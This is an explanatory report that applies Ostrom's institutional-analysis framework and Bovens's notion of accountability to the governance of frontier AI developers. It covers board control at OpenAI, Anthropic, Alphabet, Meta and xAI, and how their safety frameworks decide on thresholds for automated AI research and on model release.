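# How frontier AI developers and their evaluators are governed: membership, decision rules and accountability

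## The organisations, and a vocabulary for their rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples in late 2026. The company makes most of the decisions about a model, such as how far to train it, which dangers to test for, when to release it and to whom, and when to stop. Laws constrain some of these decisions, but many of the rules that apply to them are in corporate charters, company policies and private contracts, which outsiders can see only in part.

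McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, summarises governance as what determines "who can do what to whom, and on whose authority". For frontier AI, that question applies to both the developers and the shared evaluation bodies. These bodies are organisations that test or review the models or safety practices of more than one developer, or that set common terms for doing so. They include METR, a research nonprofit in California; the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body; and the Frontier Model Forum, an association that several developers founded in 2023.

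### Types of evaluation body

These bodies do similar-sounding work, but different people control them. METR is a private organisation with its own board and funders. Irregular, a security company that tests how well models can carry out cyber attacks, is also private, but it sells its services, so the developer whose model it tests may also be its customer. Both kinds of evaluator normally get access to a model by agreement with its developer.

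State institutes belong to a government, which sets their budget and appoints their head. They include the British institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. A state institute can draw on secret knowledge about weapons or hostile states that a private evaluator rarely has. It still needs a statute or an agreement to enter a company or inspect a model, because being part of government does not by itself give it that right.

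In a membership association, the developers are the members. The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces common terms (shared definitions, recommended testing practices and channels for sharing information about threats), and the companies expected to follow those terms also steer the Forum. An unfavourable finding about one developer would therefore be awkward for an association in a way that it is not for METR.

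Most evaluators work outside the developer and send questions or tasks to a model through an interface the developer provides. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff.

### The action situation

Comparing a company's board with a government institute and a trade association requires terms that fit all three. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, developed such terms while studying how farmers and fishers share irrigation canals and fishing grounds. The result is the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework. *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (Ostrom 2005) describes it at length, and *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom 2011) gives a shorter account. In Ostrom's sense, a framework only names the things an analyst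 has to look at. To make predictions, the analyst then adds theories and models, such as game theory.

Ostrom's basic unit is the action situation, a setting in which participants with given positions, options and information produce an outcome. Board meetings and negotiations over access to a model are both examples. She describes every action situation by the same seven elements: the participants, the positions they hold, the actions each position allows, the outcomes those actions lead to, the information participants have about how actions lead to outcomes, the control they have over that link, and the costs and benefits they attach to actions and outcomes.

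The outcome of one action situation can also become an input to another. Ostrom's example is a bill passed by the US House of Representatives, which has little value until the Senate and the president have acted on it. Similarly, an outside test of a model produces a report, which has an effect only through a later situation in which somebody reads it and can act on it.

Rules shape all seven elements. Ostrom defines a rule as a shared understanding, backed by enforcement, about what people must, must not or may do. In the grammar that she and Sue Crawford devised, a complete rule has five parts: the people it applies to; the must, must not or may; an action or outcome, called the aim; the conditions under which it applies; and an "or else", the penalty for breaking it. A statement that lacks the "or else" is a norm. For example, "Developers must report serious incidents within fifteen days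 or else pay a fine" is a rule, but without the fine it would be a norm, however firmly worded, unless a penalty appeared elsewhere.

Someone also has to carry out the "or else." Ostrom and Crawford model this with two extra players, a monitor who looks for violations and a sanctioner who imposes the fine, both of whom give something up to do their job. A player multiplies the fine by the probability that the sanctioner will impose it. A company that expects to pay a $10 million fine one time in a hundred has reason to count it as $100,000. If the players expect the monitor or the sanctioner to shirk, they can ignore the fine, and little but their own scruples keeps them from breaking the rule.

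### The seven types of rule

Ostrom and Crawford sort rules by their aim, which is the element of the action situation that each rule changes most directly. There are seven elements, and so seven types of rule.

Position rules create roles, such as director, trustee or evaluator, and may fix how many people hold each. Boundary rules determine who is eligible for a role, how an eligible person enters it, and how a holder leaves it. Entry may be open to any eligible person who wants it, or it may require an invitation from people already inside or winning a contest. It may also be compulsory, as with jury duty. Ostrom calls a participant's ability to leave a basic limit on others' power over them. A person whom others can remove at will is in a much weaker position than one with a fixed term.

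Choice rules specify what the holder of a position must, must not or may do at a given point, depending on what has happened before. They include rules on who may put a proposal on the agenda. When several people share control over one action, an aggregation rule determines who takes part in the decision, how much weight each participant has and what formula is used to reach a decision. Majority and unanimity rules treat everybody alike, while other aggregation rules let one person decide alone, give one person a veto, or require a committee's approval before the full group can act. Every aggregation rule also needs a clause on what happens when too few agree.

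Information rules cover who may, must or must not tell what to whom, how often, and how accuracy is checked. Payoff rules attach rewards or penalties to actions and outcomes.

Scope rules concern the outcomes that a decision may affect, and are easily confused with choice rules. "Run these five tests before release" is a choice rule because it prescribes an action. "A released model must not give working instructions for a nerve agent" is a scope rule because it prescribes a result and leaves the method open. Regulators often have to choose between the two kinds of rule, and Ostrom notes that many find forbidden actions easier to verify than results.

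Many rules fit two types at once. For example, a requirement that an evaluator sign a secrecy agreement before it gets access to a model is both a condition of entry and a limit on speech. *Institutional Analysis of Rules-In-Form Coding Guidelines* (Brady, Basurto and colleagues, 2018), a manual for researchers who classify legal and policy texts, assigns such a rule to the first type that fits in a fixed order: position, boundary, aggregation, payoff, information. Any remaining rule is a choice rule if it names an action and a scope rule if it names an outcome. The secrecy agreement therefore counts as a boundary rule, though its effect on what the public learns may be more interesting.

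### A release decision, worked through

Larkfield, an invented developer, has finished training a model and has to decide whether to release it. An outside evaluator tests the model first. Then a five-member committee votes, made up of the chief executive and the heads of product, research, safety and security. The table gives one rule or small group of rules of each type. Its last column gives Ostrom's default for each type, which applies if nobody has made a rule on the matter and the legal system permits whatever it does not forbid.

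| Rule type | What it governs | Rule at Larkfield | Default without such a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | There are five committee seats and one outside evaluator | Only one role exists |
| Boundary | Who enters and leaves a role | The chief executive appoints the other four members from the senior staff and may remove them; the evaluator enters by contract | Anyone can hold the role |
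| Choice | What the holder of a role must, must not or may do | The evaluator may test the model for ten working days; the chief executive must carry out the committee's decision | Everyone can do whatever is physically possible |
| Aggregation | How separate votes become one decision | Three votes out of five release the model; with fewer, Larkfield holds it back | Everyone acts independently |
| Information | Who tells what to whom | The evaluator must report to the chief executive and to nobody else; she may pass the report on | Everyone can tell anyone anything, by any channel they have |
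| Payoff | Which rewards and penalties follow | Members receive a bonus if the model reaches customers this quarter | Everyone keeps what they can obtain and defend |
| Scope | Which outcomes the decision may affect | The vote covers release to customers; it does not cover use of the model inside Larkfield | Everyone can affect anything that is physically possible |

If every entry were set to its default, any engineer able to copy the model out of the building could publish it. Ostrom compares having no rules at all to Hobbes's state of nature.

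Suppose the evaluator finds that the model gives more help with cyber attacks than Larkfield's safety framework allows without extra safeguards. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions.) The chief executive reads the report and does not share it. She and the heads of product and research vote for release. The heads of safety and security vote against it because they distrust the company's own tests. Larkfield releases the model by three votes to two.

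The outcome changes if the members, their powers and the majority rule stay the same but the information rule requires the evaluator to send its report to all five members. The head of research, who had assumed that the outside test went well, then reads the finding and votes against release. The vote is now two to three, and Larkfield holds the model back.

Alternatively, the information rule could stay the same while the aggregation rule changes from three votes out of five to four. The original three votes for release would then fall short, and the model would not be released. This rule is stricter only because of the clause in the table about what happens when there are too few votes. If that clause instead let the chief executive decide whenever fewer than four members agreed either way, she would release the model. She would also have more power than under simple majority, because stopping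 her would take all four of her colleagues rather than three.

Experiments support the importance of that clause. Ostrom reports a series by Grether, Isaac and Plott in which laboratory committees divided up airport landing slots under a unanimity rule. The experimenters varied what happened if a committee failed to agree. In one version everyone kept the slots they already had, in another slots were assigned at random, and in a third the experimenters took slots from those with the most and gave them to those with few or none. The committees' decisions depended strongly on which fallback was in force. Ostrom concludes that analysts should study whole configurations of rules, since the effect of any one rule depends on the others.

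The same dependence appears in the version of Larkfield where all five members see the report and the committee votes against release. If the choice rule is changed so that the chief executive *may*, rather than *must*, carry out the committee's decision, the committee becomes advisory and she can release the model anyway. The boundary rule gives her another way to avoid being blocked, because it lets her replace the head of research before the vote. Reforming the information rule achieves little while those two rules favour her.

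Ostrom illustrates the difference between *must* and *may* with a small game. Two households start with goods worth 10 each. If the first offers to trade, the second can exchange honestly, which leaves both with 15, or snatch the goods, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 20. The first household expects the snatch and offers nothing, so both stay at 10. Fixing this takes seven new rules, under which a judge *must* return stolen goods and make the thief forfeit its own. Snatching then leaves the second household with nothing, so it prefers to trade. But if the rule is only that the judge *may* punish, and the head of the second household is the judge's brother, the outcome is no longer predictable.

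### Three levels of rules

Ostrom separates three levels of decision-making. At the operational level, people act within rules they take as given, such as when Larkfield's committee votes on a model. At the collective-choice level, people make or change the operational rules. Larkfield's board of directors would be acting at this level if it raised the threshold from three votes to four. Legislatures, regulators and courts also make collective choices, which reach the company from outside. At the constitutional level, people settle who may take part in collective choices and by what procedure. Examples include a charter provision on who elects Larkfield's board, and the founding of an association of developers, when the founders agree on who may join and how members will vote.

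Deeper rules are usually harder and slower to change, which makes them useful to anyone who wants to rely on them. A committee can reverse its vote in an afternoon, but replacing the people who appoint the committee may take a shareholders' meeting or a lawsuit. The durability of a safeguard therefore depends on the rules for changing it. For example, a published promise never to release a model above some level of danger is weaker if a single executive can revise the policy than if revision needs the consent of people whom the executive cannot remove.

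The same people often act at several levels, sometimes without noticing. In Ostrom's example, a boss asks an employee, "How about changing the way we do X?", and when the two agree on a better way, they have moved from working under a rule to making one. She adds that people making a constitutional choice may believe they are only fixing a problem with the way they have been making policy. In a young company that writes its procedures as it goes, a hurried decision about who attends a meeting can be an unnoticed constitutional choice.

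### Rules-in-form and rules-in-use

All of Larkfield's rules so far were rules-in-form, the rules as written. Ostrom's main interest is in rules-in-use, the ones people follow. She identifies these by what participants would refer to if their colleagues asked them to explain and justify an action. For example, the written policy might give the evaluator ten working days. If the evaluator had four at each of the last three releases, nobody objected, and staff now plan their launches around four, then the rule-in-use is four days.

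The two can come to differ without any bad faith. People write rules in ordinary words, and new technology changes what those words have to cover. A policy on "release" may have been written when release meant one public launch. If Larkfield then lets ten partner firms try a model early, it is unclear whether the policy applies, and whoever at the company decides is in practice making the rule.

Finding out rules-in-use is slow work. Participants often do not think of them as rules, and Ostrom warns that a questionnaire to a random sample will not uncover them. Her researchers got reliable answers only from repeated conversations on the spot. Brady and colleagues state that they developed their methods for written documents, not unwritten rules. An outsider who studies a frontier developer mostly has documents, supplemented by staff testimony, court records and the occasional leak. This limited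 evidence and the changing membership of these organisations limit what an outsider can learn by using the framework here.

### Accountability

Companies and governments use "accountability" as a term of praise, meaning roughly open and responsible behaviour. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can call an actor to account. Only the mechanism can be identified from an organisation's rules.

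Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. An arrangement that lacks any of these parts may still be worthwhile, but it is not accountability under this definition.

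The consequences need only be possible, and they need not be legal penalties. Bovens counts fines and dismissal, but also a ruined reputation, a reward for good conduct, and a veto by which the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. Someone other than the forum may bring them about. For example, many audit offices can expose waste but cannot punish it, so parliament has to put pressure on the minister. The obligation to explain can also be informal, or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

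Transparency alone does not amount to accountability in this sense, because a company can publish a report that no particular body is assigned to examine. Consultation does not either, because it gathers opinions before a decision is made, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

By this definition nobody outside Larkfield holds its committee to account. The evaluator tests the model, but it is owed no explanation by the committee and cannot question the members or do anything about their vote. Publishing the evaluator's report would change only the information rule. If a regulator could require the company to justify a release within thirty days, question its executives, and fine it or order the model withdrawn, the regulator would be a forum in the full sense. It could also use the evaluator's report as evidence, if Larkfield's contract with the evaluator allowed the regulator to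 receive it.

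## Who holds seats and voting rights inside a developer

Larkfield's chief executive could bypass her committee because she could replace its members. At a real company, the board of directors has similar power over the chief executive because it can hire and dismiss her. Whoever chooses the directors therefore has power over everything the company does, including its safety decisions. A charity chooses the directors at OpenAI, a trust and a group of founders choose them at Anthropic, and one shareholder effectively chooses them at Meta.

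### The ordinary rules, and the public benefit corporation

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, sets default rules. Stockholders elect the directors, with one vote per share, and a majority can vote a director out. To change the charter (the founding document, which creates the share classes and board seats), the board proposes an amendment, which stockholders with a majority of the votes must then approve. A class of shares that would lose rights normally also votes separately. Founders who want to keep control while selling most of the company use the charter to replace the one-vote default, usually by giving their own shares ten votes each.

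OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses as public benefit corporations. Such a company names a public purpose in its charter, and its directors must balance that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. This duty gives the directors a defence if investors sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. It is a rule in Ostrom's full sense because it has an "or else", a penalty for breaking it. But it helps outsiders much less, because in Delaware only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

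A company can also give up public benefit corporation status fairly easily. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of votes drop it unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped the equivalent status in Nevada in 2024, and the public learned of it more than a year later from a CNBC report. Because the status can be dropped this easily, both OpenAI and Anthropic have added a second protection, a body that appoints directors and doesn't hold an ordinary investor's stake in profits.

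### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it added a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them capped returns, and the charity's board kept control of both. Microsoft became the largest investor without getting a board seat.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the formal power to do this, and no investor could remove them for it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the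 board. He regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

The rules on appointments did not change during those days, and the outgoing directors used their power of appointment to decide who would succeed them. But Ostrom's point that being able to leave limits what others can do to a person applied to almost the whole staff at once. If they had left, the board would have had little left to govern.

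In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the charity's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both supervise charities' assets, so they had a say in the plan that investors and competitors lacked.

The recapitalisation that followed took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. A 26% holding would not control an ordinary election, so the Foundation also has special voting rights that Microsoft lacks. The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them at any time.

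The two attorneys general attached conditions, Delaware in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding. The Foundation must keep its power over the Group's board. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the balancing Delaware law requires. OpenAI must also give notice before making significant changes to its governance.

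Another condition concerns the safety and security committee, which can require safeguards and hold back a release. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and the Group's board cannot abolish it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He may not sit on the Group's board, but he may attend its meetings and see its papers.

The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, so nearly everyone with the power to remove the Group's directors was one of them. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, Kolter included, who were not on the Group's board. Two would still be a small minority. The Foundation's directors also still choose their own successors, as they did in 2023, which leaves the attorneys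 general as the only outsiders with formal power over the arrangement. Both are elected politicians, and their successors may care about it more or less than they did.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers received Class A shares, the only one of five classes on sale.

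Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, describes two classes of stock that divide control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class gives its holder any share of the profits.

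#### The Trust

Anthropic describes the Trust in its prospectus as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust is supposed to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In January 2026, they appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, was the newest trustee at the time of a later Anthropic announcement.

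The Trust elects four of the seven directors. It has no authority over daily management or strategy and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

The Trust's four seats out of seven give it a majority of Anthropic's sitting directors only when all four are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the contributor loops (2026), lists the board as of 7 October, shortly before the prospectus. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. The board could therefore split three to three, and under the charter then in force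 the chief executive broke ties. In the prospectus, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the authorised seats, so a delay in filling a vacancy could again leave the Trust without a majority of sitting directors.

#### The founders' share

The founders' majority is recent. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing extra votes for its leaders for the first time, to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic later published its confidential drafts of the prospectus, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared them. The first draft had no founders' share, and a later one added it with no expiry date.

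Its 50.1% is fixed, so selling more stock does not dilute it. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, according to Financial Express, whose figures include some options. If they act together, they therefore have well over 50.1% of the votes in a general vote.

Each remaining founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share. If a majority of them cannot agree, the Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Public investors therefore have the most influence when the founders are divided. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), complained that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in how the company is run. This is accurate while a majority of the founders agree, but slightly overstated because of the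 fallback.

The two remaining share classes, N and E, are smaller. Class N shares have the same economic rights as Class A but no votes, except where the law requires them. They go mainly to strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, whose stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google's lack of votes matters because it develops competing models. Class E shares go to employees other than the founders and have votes on only a few matters. Their number depends almost entirely on how much stock an employee has pledged to charity, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

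#### Who can change the arrangement

A supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped to design the Trust. They called this a failsafe and said the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but they published no percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that if a few large investors can reach the threshold together, the trustees have only as much power as those investors allow them.

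On 7 October 2026, loops searched Anthropic's charter for the override that would let stockholders abolish the Trust against its will, and did not find it. Under the charter, converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of other classes. Any such override had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The override's threshold, on which the objection depends, was therefore secret, at least until the offering.

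On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees' share class votes with them. If he is right, the new share classes give the founders more influence than they had in 2023 and outside investors less. The founders still appear to need the board's support, because Delaware's default procedure requires the board to propose any charter amendment, and the Trust elects most of the board. The Trust's directors cannot rewrite the charter on their own either, because the founders could vote down their proposal.

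Anthropic also has rules for what happens when each special class of shares ends. Once most founders have left and Class F has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A hostile buyer would then need at least two annual elections to win a majority of those seats. If Class T stock ends, the directors must still follow the public-benefit provisions.

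### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other large developers have no body like the Trust or the Foundation. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside stockholders. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each, so they can elect the board that oversees Pichai.

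When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. They later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over the most powerful systems. This would have required Google to give up rights it had acquired in the purchase. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta's shares but has about 61% of the votes, because he holds shares that carry ten votes each, so he can elect and remove every director. Outside stockholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share and lost. But in 2017 a lawsuit led the company to drop a plan for new non-voting stock, which was meant to preserve his control. The Legal 500 reports that stockholders have now challenged another recapitalisation with the same aim in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

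xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Regulatory filings from before the listing gave Musk about 79% of SpaceX's votes. A director who wanted to restrain the AI business would depend for her seat on the man who runs it. The merger also put that business under a board with rockets and satellites to look after.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also names the New York Times as a model. The Ochs-Sulzberger family elects about 70% of the Times's directors through a special class of stock, to protect the newspaper's independence. Anthropic combines that method with a founders' majority like Zuckerberg's, but gives power over most board seats to trustees who do not own the company.

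Listing tends to make such arrangements harder to change. The Legal 500 advises founders to design control before they sell the first public share, and contrasts Anthropic with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders are in court because they tried to add control seven years after going public. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus stated the terms, so investors who bought shares at $83 have little reason to say they were surprised. Without the listing, outsiders would probably still have to guess the founders' voting power.

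### The case for these structures, and how they can fail

The argument for protecting a mission through board seats is that investors may want a company to sell a model before a rival does, even when the company sees a danger in it. Ordinary directors answer to those investors. Trustees without shares lose nothing personally if the company earns less, and investors cannot vote them out. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives an example in which the Trust could encourage the company's leaders to assess future models for catastrophic risk instead of prioritizing being first to market above everything else.

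On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure makes the part about business pressure more believable, because outside stockholders cannot replace him for keeping the promise. If he breaks it, only the board can replace him, so that decision rests largely with the Trust.

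Much therefore depends on the trustees, and Mowshowitz doubts that they are the right people. He regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of its recent appointees, a judge and a central banker, fit that description. Experience of independent institutions helps trustees resist pressure, but they also have to be able to recognise a technical danger even when the founders, who know far more about the models, have explained it away. They also cannot rely on an independent nominating committee. The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. That status exempts Anthropic from having to keep the committee independent, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it.

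Investors have no formal means of overriding the mission at OpenAI, and Anthropic's listing seems to have made it harder for them to do so there. But investors and suppliers can put pressure on a board in other ways. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a pause of some months, but it might not survive one of several years, regardless of who elected its directors.

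Founders are harder to guard against. They know the company best, staff may leave with them, and at Anthropic they also have votes. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had complete formal control but lost a conflict within a week to a chief executive without any formal control. Anthropic's Trust has not yet faced a public conflict of that kind. If one came, employees would have influence through both their Class E votes and their ability to resign.

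There is good reason to allow a mission-protecting body to be overridden. Trustees who choose one another can become lazy or captured like anybody else, and without an override nobody could correct them. The Trust's 2023 designers gave this as their reason for the failsafe and called the Trust a "modest experiment". In Anthropic's current version, however, the people best placed to overrule the trustees are the founders, whose conduct the trustees most need to check. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI are better placed in that respect because they have no stake in the company, but they know far less about what happens inside it.

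The table sets out the rules for each position. "Not public" marks a gap in the record at the date shown.

| Position | Who appoints | Who removes | Who can amend the rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group director | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation must keep this power under the attorneys general's conditions; terms of private investor agreements not public | October 2025 |
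| OpenAI Foundation director | Sitting Foundation directors | Foundation directors | Foundation board, with notice to the attorneys general of significant changes | October 2025 |
| Chair of OpenAI's safety and security committee | Foundation board | Foundation board | Foundation board, within the attorneys general's conditions | October 2025 |
| Anthropic director, four Trust seats | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders together with employees, on thezvi's reading | November 2026; one seat vacant on 7 October |
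| Anthropic director, other three seats | Stockholders, with 50.1% of votes held by Founder LLC | Stockholders, by Delaware's default | Board proposes, stockholders approve, by Delaware's default | November 2026 |
| Anthropic trustee | Sitting trustees, for one year | Not public | Supermajority of stockholders, in the 2023 account; percentage and trust agreement not public | October 2026 |
| Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's management | Alphabet; internal terms not public | 2025 |
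| Alphabet director | Stockholders; Page and Brin have just over half the votes | Same | Board proposes, stockholders approve | 2025 |
| Meta director | Stockholders; Zuckerberg has about 61% of votes | Same | Board proposes, stockholders approve; recapitalisation under challenge in court in late 2026 | 2025 |
| SpaceX director, overseeing xAI | Stockholders; Musk had about 79% of votes | Same | Board and stockholders; internal terms for the AI business not public | Before the June 2026 listing |

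## Who decides on training, release and pauses

Directors choose the people who run a frontier developer, but executives and senior staff make most decisions about a particular model, under the company's safety framework. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

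All three frameworks set a threshold for each dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards for any model that crosses it. They all cover automated AI research, because a model that can improve AI systems by itself could make every other danger arrive sooner. Suppose staff at each company suspect that a new model can do this.

### Measuring a capability and declaring a threshold crossed

Each company's own staff do most of the measuring. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's staff run automated tests that they can repeat often, and check the results with slower "deep dives". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, uses the findings to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. For AI research, a model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI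 researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and Critical if it can do the research entirely by itself. One sign that a model has reached Critical would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

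Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard because gains multiply. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, models improve as though they had nine times the computing power. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that. The comparison also depends on Anthropic's estimate of how fast progress would be without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. In July the company decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed research up a lot but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. It reasons that a steady pace would probably continue rather than accelerate.

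According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both findings can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is going.

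A forecast of this kind depends heavily on the forecasters' judgement. Anthropic has admitted that it was sometimes slow to notice when its models began to develop faster, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

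Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests. Company staff try to set the alert level low enough that a model triggers it before reaching a "critical capability level".

### Recommending, deciding and overruling

Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's advisory group reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members and may act without waiting for their advice. The board's safety and security committee can review the chief executive's decision, and the board can reverse it.

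OpenAI has since added more points at which a model needs approval. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own employees) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. This improves on a procedure that concentrates on public release, because a model can cause harm while employees are still testing it. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and this wording does not specify which decisions must reach the group or who can keep a decision from it.

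Anthropic's experts assess the risks of its models in a Risk Report, which they revise after comments from colleagues and usually from some trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment can go ahead. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal comments after approval. They can object, but the chief executive and the officer don't ordinarily have to ask them before deciding.

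The board and the Trust must both approve a report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose the same danger. Requiring both approvals makes sense because every company could use this argument at once to justify almost any release. However, the people who write the report can strongly influence how important the argument appears.

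The Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must commission such a review itself if a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. It is unclear whether November's declaration triggers this duty, because Anthropic says its newest model has not crossed the threshold.

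At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. A corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release. The framework's earlier February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including a safety council inside Google DeepMind and a compliance council at Google. Outsiders do not know how these councils reach their decisions or when Demis Hassabis or Sundar Pichai can overrule them.

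### What goes on record

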